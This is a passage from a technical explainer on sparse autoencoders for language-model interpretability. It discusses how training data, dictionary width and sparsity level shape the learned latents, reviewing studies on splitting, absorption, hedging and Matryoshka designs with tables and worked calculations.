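A network's own samples also favour some texts over others. The first tokens of Gemma 2B's samples covered only 0.4% of its vocabulary, and a base model sampled without a prompt will rarely write a harmful request followed by a refusal. Sampling from the network makes the text more typical of the network, but the text still contains few examples of rare behaviour.

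### How much text is enough

Researchers train many SAEs on hundreds of millions or billions of tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) asked how much of this data is necessary. They trained four kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 160M and Qwen3 8B, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens of web text, and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million.

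Reconstruction came close to its 500-million-token level very early. In one ReLU configuration on Gemma, the SAE recovered 0.993 of the prediction loss with 5 million tokens and 0.995 with 500 million. Such high recovery was easier to achieve because about 1,300 to 1,400 latents were active on an average token, in a space of 2,304 dimensions. But BatchTopK SAEs with far fewer active latents also came close to their 500-million-token level early. Concept detection scores barely depended on the amount of data, and editing scores rose and fell without a clear trend.

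The latents themselves took much longer to settle. The table uses Paulo and Belrose's rule to compare each dictionary with the one trained on 500 million tokens. "Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder matchings agree, and "shared" means that both cosines are also at least 0.7.

| Gemma 2 2B | Training tokens | Same partner | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
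| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Having the same partner is weak evidence that two latents match if their cosine similarity is low. For example, one latent in a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens responded to words about cancer and medical research, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

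Even two SAEs trained on the full data with different seeds would not match completely, so the ceiling for these percentages is below 100%. The effect of the amount of data is also hard to separate from the effect of training length. Ghosh and colleagues say that they kept the number of training steps fixed, but also that they used each activation vector once, in batches of 2,048. At that rate, 5 million vectors would last about 2,400 steps and 500 million would last about 244,000.

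Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the total amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a random fraction of it will approach the same dictionary as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that this solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. The experiments with seeds cast doubt on both assumptions. The proof also requires the smaller sample to come from the same population, so it gives no reason to expect a chat SAE and a web SAE to converge, however much text each is trained on.

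Even within one stream of text, selecting activation vectors non-randomly changes the population the SAE is trained on. When Ghosh and colleagues picked vectors that were as far apart as possible, the average vector length in the smallest sample rose by 29%. The resulting SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately than those trained on random samples, but their latents scored better on automatic interpretation in 79% of the comparisons, perhaps simply because extreme cases are easier to describe.

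### Structure in the data or in the network

A more serious objection to all of these dictionaries is that they could include directions the network doesn't use. An SAE is trained to find directions that compress activation vectors well, and a direction could do this because its concept is common in the data. In *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, Heimersheim imagines a language model trained on text that excludes Wikipedia. If someone then trains an SAE on text that includes it, the SAE may well learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation format, even though representing that format never helped the model in training.

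Heimersheim objects to SAE latents that exist only because the SAE's training text contains a cluster. He argues that matching this text to the network's own training data would not remove these latents, because a concept can be common in that data without the network using it. He does not mind if an SAE misses a feature that is absent from its training text.

Critics of SAEs make the same point with another thought experiment. Suppose a network draws animals on request. Its first layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its later layers draw an animal with those attributes. An SAE trained on the later layers over many animal requests might find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant". These latents would be easy to interpret and would reconstruct the vectors well, but the drawing layers have no unit for giraffes. Someone who knew the fifty numbers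 could set them to draw a unicorn, but couldn't learn that this was possible from a list of known animals.

Unlike this network, a language model does thousands of different things, but only a few of them on any one token. Its features could therefore be sparse across tasks even if each task uses many continuous variables at once. The dictionary's limited size also helps keep the SAE from cataloguing examples. If 10,000 latents have to cover 100 tasks, each task gets 100 on average, which is enough for the fifty variables but not for a thousand animals. The size limit only partly prevents cataloguing, because the sparsity penalty still favours listing the animals. The limit also helps less as the training data gets narrower. If all 10,000 latents are available for animals, the SAE has room to list giraffes, young giraffes and fat giraffes separately. Domain-specific training may therefore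 reveal rare features while making the SAE more likely to catalogue examples.

One check is to train SAEs on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size, trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens, and had a language model describe a sample of the latents and test the descriptions.

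The scores for random networks were often close to those for trained ones, especially in the larger models. They fell to about chance only when Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector. Reconstruction also did not reliably distinguish trained networks from random ones.

A random network can preserve structure from its input. If an input vector is a sparse sum of features, *x* = *Dz*, then multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives (*WD*)*z*. The feature directions change but the sparse coefficients *z* do not, so an SAE can recover *z* even though *W* is untrained. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their input look sparser, but they don't determine which effect explains their results.

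As with the random GPT-2 that Gerasimov and colleagues tested, a good interpretability score doesn't prove that the network learned the feature. But the experiment doesn't show that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks, and Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that it does. They measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. In random networks most latents activated mainly on one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as you'd expect if those latents represent something more abstract than a word.

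Other controls separate trained from random networks more clearly. One is whether latents recur across seeds, which those from the random GPT-2 rarely did. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead examines computation, measuring how much changing each latent before a block changes each latent after it. Fewer of these connections matter in trained networks than in random ones. This was true for ordinary SAEs, and the gap grew when SAE training also rewarded sparse connections. Both controls suggest that SAEs on trained networks pick up something that training put there, but they describe whole dictionaries and can't show that any particular latent does so.

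Heimersheim proposes a stricter test for individual latents, which is to tell five real SAE latents from five made-up directions with similar properties, using the network but not the dataset. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) takes a step towards this by interpreting latents from the weights they read from and write to, without any corpus, and checking the interpretations with interventions. The latents still come from an SAE trained on data, so one would also need to show that made-up directions give worse results.

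Interventions alone can't show whether a latent matches a feature the network uses. Removing the "giraffe" direction would change drawings of giraffes, because that direction combines many of the fifty numbers. Testing a latent on inputs unlike the SAE's training data is more informative. Heimersheim gives the example of a latent for strategic deception that an SAE learned from games of Risk and Civilization. If the network uses a broader feature for power, the latent could miss deception elsewhere. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested whether latents in Gemma 2 could identify questions that the model can answer, and found that their performance on new domains was inconsistent.

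### Another population or a bad sample

The five tests give a mostly favourable result for the web and chat SAEs. Both SAEs pass the same-target test because they describe the same layer of the same network and can process the same conversation. They would fail it if one had come from the base model and the other from the chat model. Frequency provides the translation between them, because it explains why one has a latent for harm in general and the other has one for harmful requests. Neither dominates, since each reconstructs the kind of text it was trained on better at a lower L0.

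Kissane and colleagues trained one SAE per dataset, so they could not compare seeds. Cho and colleagues report how well SAEs with different seeds agree when trained on the same dataset, but not how well SAEs trained on different datasets agree. Neither study therefore shows that the data affects the latents more than the seed does.

To be accurate, a claim based on a sparse dictionary has to specify the kind of text it covers. Harmful requests may well be too rare in web text to get one of the Pile SAE's 32,768 latents, but it would be false to claim that Qwen has no direction for refusing, even though the SAE seems to support that. Likewise, if the evidence for a latent's description comes only from medical questions, the description should include that limit until someone has tested the latent on other text.

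Choosing a dataset that never triggers the behaviour under study is a defect for that study, even if the dataset is excellent for another. Researchers can catch this by counting relevant examples before training. In the worked case above, if each harmful request took up one token, 5 million web tokens would contain about 500 requests and 5 million chat tokens would contain 50,000. If the count is near zero, failing to find a latent for the behaviour is no evidence about the network.

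Too little data from the right population is a different kind of defect. With 5 million tokens, most latents in both Gemma dictionaries failed to match those from the 500-million-token run, although the text came from the same population. The detection scores were about as good, so such a dictionary may still suit someone who only needs a rough detector, but it is a poor basis for claims about individual latents.

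## Choosing the dictionary width

Width is the strongest candidate for a viewpoint among the five settings, because dictionaries of different widths can still describe the same thing. A dictionary with 768 latents and one with 98,304 can both describe the activation vectors that a network computes from the same page of text. If two dictionaries differ in layer or training text, it is less clear that they describe the same thing.

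As a dictionary gets wider, broad latents split into narrower ones, and new latents appear for information that the small dictionary missed. Some latents combine into composites such as "red triangle". Wider dictionaries also separate correlated features that a small one mixes together because it has too few latents. A narrow dictionary could be a fair view of the network in one of these respects and wrong in another.

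### New latents in a wider dictionary

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, doubling the width each time and keeping the sparsity penalty the same. The table shows five of them.

| Width | L0 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

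The error keeps falling, but more and more slowly. Going from 768 to 1,536 latents lowers it by 0.50, while going from 49,152 to 98,304 lowers it by only 0.07.

Leask and colleagues used stitching to find out what the extra latents in a wider dictionary do. They added one latent from the wider dictionary to the narrower dictionary's reconstruction and measured the error again. If the error fell, they called the latent a novel latent, because it supplied information that the narrow dictionary lacked. If the error rose, they called it a reconstruction latent, because the narrow dictionary already represented that information and the sum now included it twice.

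Trying every combination of latents would take too long, so they used decoder cosines as a shortcut. In GPT-2, latents whose closest counterpart in the narrow dictionary had a cosine below 0.7 tended to lower the error, and the others tended to raise it. They repeated the experiment with two Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which have 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and found a threshold of about 0.4. A latent with a best cosine of 0.5 would count as novel in GPT-2 but not in Gemma, so it is risky to reuse one network's threshold for another.

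By this rule, 657 (43%) of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary are novel compared with the smallest. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites the same study for a figure of one third. One of the 657 responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. On tokens where this latent is active, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the larger dictionary's is 0.29 higher. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%, about half the gap in error between the two dictionaries.

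Chance differences between training runs can't explain the 43% figure. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 94% of the latents had a counterpart above the threshold, so only 6% would have looked novel. The comparison would need to be repeated at larger widths, because dictionaries trained from different seeds overlap less as they get wider.

The missing latents limit what anyone can conclude from a narrow dictionary. According to Leask and colleagues, Templeton and colleagues found that a larger SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. Someone who searched only the smaller SAE might have concluded that the network does not distinguish those elements.

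### Broad latents that split

The remaining 57% of the larger dictionary's latents mostly capture the same information as the smaller dictionary, but often divide it more finely. Leask and colleagues mention a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

To handle such cases, they linked every pair of latents whose cosine was above the threshold and exchanged whole linked groups between the dictionaries. The exchanges almost always lowered L0, because the direction of a comma latent can include the general punctuation direction, so one latent can be active instead of two. According to the main text, the exchanges improved reconstruction on average, but according to an appendix caption, they generally made it worse. Both could be true if a few exchanges improved it a lot.

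When a split is clean, the two dictionaries are easy to reconcile, because the broad latent is active whenever one of the narrow ones is. The wide dictionary is better for finding commas, and the narrow one is better for finding punctuation in general. A reader of the wide dictionary could still wrongly conclude that the network has no general representation of punctuation. As Bussmann and colleagues point out, the general direction may be the one the network uses, even when it appears in the wide dictionary only as a shared part of the narrow latents' directions.

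When a broad latent splits, it sometimes stops responding to cases that a narrower latent now covers, a defect known as absorption. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found that a latent for female words stopped responding to "Lily" in a wider dictionary, because a new latent responded to that name instead.

It can also be hard to tell whether two latents are parent and child. Researchers often check only that the supposed parent is active whenever the child is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent for times and dates that passed this check as the parent of a latent for words like "Republican" and "Democrat", because it happened to be weakly active on those words. A latent that is active on a fifth of all tokens can pass as the parent of almost anything. Cao and colleagues therefore also train a linear classifier to detect when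 the child is active, and require the decoder directions of both latents to be among the five closest to the classifier's direction. A claim that one dictionary's latents are finer versions of another's should pass both checks.

### Latents that combine

In the example of coloured shapes, the sparsity penalty favoured nine composites, such as "red triangle", over six separate colours and shapes. An SAE with only six latents can't learn all nine composites, but a seventh latent is enough for it to start learning them.

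| Dictionary | Average L0 | Average L1 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three colours and three shapes | 2 | 2 | Perfect |
| The same six and "red triangle" | 1.7 | 1.82 | Perfect |
| All nine combinations | 1 | 1.41 | Perfect |

The seventh latent adds no information, but it lowers the sparsity penalty. With 100 colours and 100 shapes there would be 10,000 combinations, so a dictionary of realistic size would have composite latents only for the common ones.

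Leask and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2, where some latents in a wide dictionary had high cosine similarity to several latents in a narrower one. A latent that had only split off from one broader latent should be similar to just that one. To break the composites down, they trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions instead of activation vectors. Theirs described the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary using 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each direction.

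A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A latent for rugby had meta-latents for sports, Ireland and words beginning with R. To test the meta-latent descriptions, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini those for a single latent and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It picked the right one 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

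The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. This relation meets the requirement of the translation test because it expresses a wide dictionary's latents in terms of a narrow one's.

But the translation is incomplete. The meta-SAE explains 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the other 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The meta-SAE also describes only how the directions are arranged, so GPT-2 could still use a representation of Einstein as a unit, even if its direction lies close to a sum of others. The meta-latents are probably not the final building blocks either, because somebody had to choose the meta-SAE's width and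 sparsity too.

Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs do not find "canonical" units, by which they mean a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further.

### Latents that persist

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend a more optimistic view. They suppose that each of a network's vectors is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a very long list. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an SAE of limited size will approximately recover the most common atomic features in its training data if its sparsity level is suitable. A larger SAE should recover the same features and some rarer ones.

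The nine composites in the table seem to refute this because they describe every shape with fewer active latents than the six "atoms" do, but colour and shape always have a strength of 1 in the table, whereas Peng and colleagues assume that the strengths vary independently. If red has strength 1 and triangle has strength 0.5, the vector is (1, 0.5). The composite points along (1, 1), so the closest it can get is (0.75, 0.75), which leaves a squared error of 0.125. The six separate latents still reconstruct the vector perfectly. Peng and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, no other dictionary can describe every vector exactly with fewer active latents, and that any smaller dictionary that describes every vector exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many.

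The expected amount of composition therefore depends partly on whether features vary independently in strength. For Einstein, being a scientist and being German are always present together, so combining them into one feature loses little.

Peng and colleagues tested their theory by training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in the dictionaries with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in all five larger sizes. The theory also predicts that a broad latent lost through splitting should return in a dictionary large enough for both the parent and its children. They found such cases in hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. Recovery was best with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents at every level of these hierarchies.

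These results don't contradict the 43% that Leask and colleagues found. Peng and colleagues count how much of a small dictionary survives in larger ones, while Leask and colleagues count how much of a larger dictionary is missing from a smaller one. A larger dictionary can keep most of the smaller one's entries and still add many new ones. But a vector for a whole text may be quite different from a vector for one token inside a language model, so the return of lost parents needs testing on token vectors. If it holds there, a dictionary of medium width could be worse than both a narrower and a wider one for finding general concepts.

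### When there are too few latents

A coarse and incomplete dictionary is often wrong even about the features it contains. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows why. If an SAE has room for only one of two correlated features, it can reduce its error by mixing some of the missing feature into the latent for the other.

One of their examples has a parent feature and a child feature that never appears without it, such as punctuation and question marks. The parent is present alone on 30% of inputs and together with the child on 10%. The two features have directions at right angles, both of length one, and the SAE has a single latent with the same encoder and decoder direction. If that direction is tilted by an angle θ from the parent towards the child, the average squared error is

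$$0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

The first term is the error on inputs with the parent alone, and the second is the error on inputs with both. A latent that points exactly along the parent has an error of 0.1. Tilting it by about 17 degrees lowers the error to 0.07, the smallest value possible. The latent that minimizes the training loss is therefore about 0.96 of the parent plus 0.29 of the child, which matches neither feature. Someone who used it to add punctuation to a model's output would also push the model towards question marks.

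A stronger sparsity penalty does not help here, because the child feature never appears alone and mixing it into the latent doesn't make the latent active more often. Chanin and colleagues found that a strong penalty can prevent the mixing when two features are only weakly correlated and each sometimes appears alone. When one feature makes the other less likely, the latent includes a negative amount of the feature without its own latent, and the penalty doesn't prevent this either. Giving the SAE a second latent fixed the problem for features that were merely correlated.

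To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, then copied each one and added 64 latents to the copy. They trained both versions on another 250 million tokens. If the old latents contained parts of features that now have their own latents, training should remove those parts and shift the old decoder directions along the new ones. The "hedging degree" is the size of this shift minus the shift along 64 random directions.

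In Gemma 2 2B, the hedging degree was much higher at widths of 4,096 and below. It fell as the dictionary grew but did not reach zero even at 65,536 latents. The SAE's layer and L0 mattered less, though a very low L0 can also cause mixing. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than SAEs with an L1 penalty.

In one case, Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and the new latent came to respond to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent whose component along the new latent's direction shrank the most responds to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking stylesheets, so one would expect this pair to be mixed.

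The random directions may be too lenient a baseline. Activation vectors vary much more along some directions than others, and ordinary drift during training could tend toward the same directions that new latents occupy. A hedging degree slightly above zero is therefore weak evidence for mixing. The steep rise at small widths is harder to attribute to drift, especially since it agrees with the calculation.

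Hedging undermines the idea that a narrow dictionary is just a summary of a wide one. In the Berkeley admissions example, every coarse figure was correct, but a hedged latent is like a figure for one department that includes some applicants from another.

### Three ways to choose

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and keeping the one that suits the task. Their tests show why it is hard to choose in advance. When they used the single best latent to detect a concept, the effect of width varied across eight datasets with no general pattern. When they removed one concept and measured the damage to others, wider dictionaries tended to do worse, though not with every increase in width. Their advice is useful when success can be measured, but it offers little help in deciding whether a network represents "punctuation" or only commas and full stops.

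Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a measure that does not need a task. They imagine sending the activation vectors to a friend in two parts, first the list of active latents for each token and then the decoder that turns those lists back into vectors. They prefer the dictionary that needs the fewest bits in total for a given reconstruction error. The decoder has to be sent only once, so with enough text nearly all the bits go on the active latents. If *B* is the number of bits needed to state how active a latent is, and *M* is the width, the cost per token is at most about

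$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 M).$$

The log term is the number of bits needed to identify each active latent. Doubling the width adds one bit per active latent, so it has to reduce L0 to be worthwhile. With 40 active latents, 16,384 to choose from and *B* = 7, describing a token takes 840 bits. With 32,768 latents, the total falls to 836 bits if L0 drops to 38, but rises if L0 drops only to 39.

Ayonrinde and colleagues estimate that a typical GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activation values directly would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, they give 13,993 bits for a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Their formula gives about 2,006, which is still more than 1,405. They note that the comparison is not quite fair because the GPT-2 dictionary's reconstruction is imperfect and the other two are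 exact.

A test of the method on images of handwritten digits compared SAEs with the same error but different widths and sparsity levels. The dictionary with the shortest description length had latents for pen strokes. Wider and sparser dictionaries had latents that looked like whole digits, while narrower and denser ones had latents for small fragments. Strokes seem the most natural parts of a digit, but digit images are a much simpler case than a language model's activations.

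Description length can also determine whether a composite latent is worth including. Suppose features A and B each appear on 10% of inputs. We can compare the description length under a dictionary that has only A and B with that under one that also has a latent for both together.

| How often both are present | Dictionary | L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | A and B | 0.20 | 0.94 |
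| 1% (independent) | A, B and the composite | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | A and B | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | A, B and the composite | 0.12 | 0.69 |

The composite always lowers L0, but it saves bits only when the features often appear together. Accepting a composite only when it saves bits would allow "Einstein" and reject many accidental pairings, but it would still allow some unwanted composites. If all nine coloured shapes are equally common, the same calculation gives 5.5 bits for the six separate latents and 4.5 bits for the nine composites, even though colour and shape are independent. The code describes each latent separately, so with six latents it uses extra bits to record that a red shape is neither green nor blue.

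A third approach is to avoid choosing. Bussmann and colleagues train one dictionary to work at several widths at once, and call it a Matryoshka SAE after the Russian nesting dolls. Apart from a small term that keeps latents from dying, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where *x̂<sub>m</sub>* is the reconstruction from only the first *m* latents. In their main experiment on Gemma 2 2B, *m* took the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the vector without help, so they tend to become general. If one of them represents female words, it has to stay active on "Lily", because a specialised latent further down the list can't fill the gap in the smallest reconstruction.

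At an L0 of 40, the results compared with those of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE as follows. The last two rows come from a test of whether the dictionary has latents for the first letter of a word.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per letter | 3 | 1 |

Composition also seems to decrease. A meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the decoder directions of a Matryoshka SAE, compared with 55% for an ordinary one. However, Matryoshka SAEs have slightly worse reconstruction and take about 50% longer to train. On networks trained to play board games, where researchers know many of the true features, they did no better than other dictionaries.

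Nested dictionaries still hedge because, as Chanin and colleagues point out, their inner levels are narrow SAEs, which mix correlated features. Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent feature's encoder direction and absorption subtracts some, so they tried to make the two cancel by giving the inner levels less weight. On Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary with each level weighted at about 0.75 of the next larger one did better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE at detecting concepts and on one test of removing them. Higher weights did better on another test meant to measure concept removal, and Chanin and colleagues can't explain why. Even in a toy example with three child features of different frequencies, no single weight worked perfectly for all three.

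More recent designs build on this one. Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE assigns each latent a parent and lets the latent be active only when its parent is. On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, the Tree SAE reconstructed vectors better than a Matryoshka SAE and had similarly little absorption. But it had more dead latents, and some of its parent-child pairs still failed the check on directions.

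Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, look for a small core of latents worth keeping at any width. They trained a Matryoshka SAE seven times on Gemma 2 2B. After each run, they selected the smallest set of general latents that accounted for 90% of the estimated effect on next-token prediction, then copied its encoder directions into the next run and froze them. They kept the 197 latents selected in both of the last two runs. This shows that the latents remained useful, but not that independent runs would find them, because the selected directions were copied from run to run.

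According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the published Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models also use a nested (Matryoshka) loss. A difference between one of these and an older Gemma Scope dictionary could therefore come from the loss, the network or the width.

### The five tests applied to width

All four effects pass the same-target test, since the vectors do not change. The table gives the other four tests.

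| Effect | Repeatable | Accurate | Translatable | Undominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Needs several seeds at both widths | Yes, unless absorption leaves gaps | Yes, if the pair passes both parent-child checks | Yes, broad and narrow latents answer different questions |
| Novel latents | Yes for the smallest GPT-2 pair, 43% against 6% | Yes, but a missing latent proves little | The narrow width explains the gap but can't fill it | The narrow dictionary survives only if small size matters |
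| Composition | Not yet measured across seeds | Yes as a detector, doubtful as a claim about basic units | Partly, with 55% of the variance explained | Yes, composites are quick to use and separate parts can be reused |
| Hedging | Probably, since it appeared in every SAE tested | No, the latent mixes two features | Yes, adding latents reveals what was mixed in | No, unless small size matters |

Splitting is the best argument for treating width as a viewpoint, and hedging is the best one against it. Both affect the same narrow dictionary, so judging the whole dictionary at once would be misleading. For example, its latent for punctuation may be a good general latent while another latent mixes separate features.

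Whether one dictionary dominates another also depends on the computing power and human effort each requires. Training a dictionary with 98,304 latents takes far more computing power than training one with 768, and a person can read through the smaller one. But for someone who downloads both from a published suite and only wants to look up a few latents, one takes about as much effort to use as the other. The narrow dictionary is then worth using only if it has general latents that the wide one has lost.

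One can test an important claim about a broad latent with the experiment by Chanin and colleagues, which adds a few latents to the narrow dictionary, continues training, and compares the result with a copy trained for equally long without them. If the broad latent's decoder direction shifts towards one of the new latents, the broad latent was probably a mixture, and it is better to hold off on the claim until a wider dictionary is available. If the direction doesn't change but the latent stops responding to some of its old inputs, the likely cause is absorption, and the narrow dictionary represented the general concept better.

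## Choosing the sparsity level

Even a dictionary with plenty of latents can mix features if too few of them may be active at once. Researchers usually treat this limit as a matter of preference, since allowing more active latents improves the reconstruction but lengthens the description of each token. Bussmann and colleagues describe reconstruction and sparsity as naturally in tension, and they compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active latents (L0). Others compare several designs at the same L0, as *ClasSAE* (2026) does at about 380. Such comparisons don't identify a correct L0.

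A few researchers think there is a correct sparsity level, which is the average number of features that the network represents on an input. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* puts this view most strongly, holding that "the only valid L0 is the true L0". If so, a dictionary with an L0 of 40 and one with an L0 of 200 can't just be shorter and longer descriptions of the same vectors, because at least one must be wrong.

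### Fifty known features

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this view on artificial data with a known true L0. They placed 50 features at right angles in a 100-dimensional space and gave them random correlations, so that some pairs tended to appear together and others tended not to. Each input contained 11 features on average. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on this data at three sparsity levels.

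At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned all 50 features exactly. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of several features, and the latents for common features were the worst. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures.

To find out why training an SAE at an L0 of 5 produced incorrect directions, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a second SAE with the 50 correct directions and the same limit of five active latents per input. Its reconstruction error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE, so minimizing the training loss at this L0 favors incorrect directions.

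The same thing happened at other levels below 11, which is a serious problem for the usual plots of error against L0. If someone invented a method that found a network's true features and compared it with ordinary SAEs at too low an L0, the plot would make the new method look worse. This problem doesn't affect comparisons above the true L0, but for a language model nobody knows in advance whether a comparison is above or below it.

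In a smaller experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. They initialized an SAE with the correct dictionary and trained it at an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from this dictionary, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, these latents gained a negative component instead.

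In a language model, as they point out, a latent for French poetry might then include a negative component of the Harry Potter feature, because the two rarely appear together. Steering with this latent would also push the model away from Harry Potter, and the opposite of a feature's direction may not represent anything in the network.

### Why mixing lowers the error

An example with two features shows how this works. Their directions, *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>0</sub>, are orthogonal unit vectors. Only *f*<sub>1</sub> is present on 20% of inputs, only *f*<sub>0</sub> on 10%, both on 10%, and neither on 60%. The SAE has one latent for each feature, but at most one latent can be active at a time. Each latent uses the same direction for its encoder and decoder.

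If both latents point exactly along their features, the SAE makes errors only on inputs with both features. It can reconstruct only one of them, which gives a squared error of 1 on those 10% of inputs, or 0.1 on average across all inputs.

Now tilt the latent for *f*<sub>1</sub> by an angle *t* towards *f*<sub>0</sub>. As in the calculation for a narrow dictionary, this adds an error on inputs with *f*<sub>1</sub> alone and reduces the error on inputs with both, so the average error is

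$$0.2\,\sin^2 t + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2t).$$

| Tilt | Error from *f*<sub>1</sub> alone | Error from both together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10° | 0.006 | 0.066 | 0.072 |
| 22.5° | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.059 |
| 45° | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |

The best tilt is 22.5 degrees, where the latent is about 0.92 of *f*<sub>1</sub> plus 0.38 of *f*<sub>0</sub>. If both latents could be active at once, the untilted dictionary would have no error, and tilting could only add error.

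Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this for TopK. Suppose that on some inputs a feature is present but its latent is not among the *k* largest, while the latent for another feature is. Tilting the active latent slightly towards the missing feature reduces the error on those inputs in proportion to the angle, and increases the error on other inputs in proportion to the square of the angle. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the average error. This means the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the loss, so training moves away from it even when it starts there.

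The theorem applies whenever some inputs have more than *k* features, even if the average input has fewer. In the example, the average number of features present is 0.5, yet a limit of one is too low for the inputs that have both. With TopK, *k* might have to be well above the true L0 to prevent mixing, and would then be too high for most inputs. BatchTopK can use more latents on the inputs that need them. When Bussmann and colleagues counted active latents, they found one on some inputs and more than 80 on others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their BatchTopK results to hold for TopK because the two rules are similar, but their theorem suggests that TopK may have no *k* that is right for every input.

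The theorem also does not explain the negative mixing. It assumes an SAE without biases, for which the best small tilt is always towards the missing feature. Suppose *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>0</sub> were still present on 30% and 20% of inputs, but together on only 2%. They would be negatively correlated, but the best tilt would still be about 4 degrees towards *f*<sub>0</sub>. In the experiments, however, negative correlations produced negative mixing, and uncorrelated features did not mix.

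The likely reason is that the SAEs in the experiments had biases, and a decoder bias can add a constant amount of a missing feature to every reconstruction. Tilting a latent then helps only if the feature is more or less common than usual when that latent is active. If it is less common, the tilt has to be in the opposite direction.

### When too many latents are active

When L0 is above its true value, the SAE can use more latents than there are features present. Many different dictionaries can then reconstruct the inputs perfectly, and the loss is no lower for the correct one.

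*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes an earlier experiment with 20 features, a true L0 of about 5, and one feature that made all the others more likely. An SAE with an L0 of 4 mixed this feature into every other latent, and the mixing was stronger at an L0 of 3. At an L0 of 6, some latents were slightly wrong, and at 8 most were badly wrong, but these errors had no consistent pattern. Setting L0 too low did the most harm to latents for common features, while setting it too high did the most harm to latents for rare ones.

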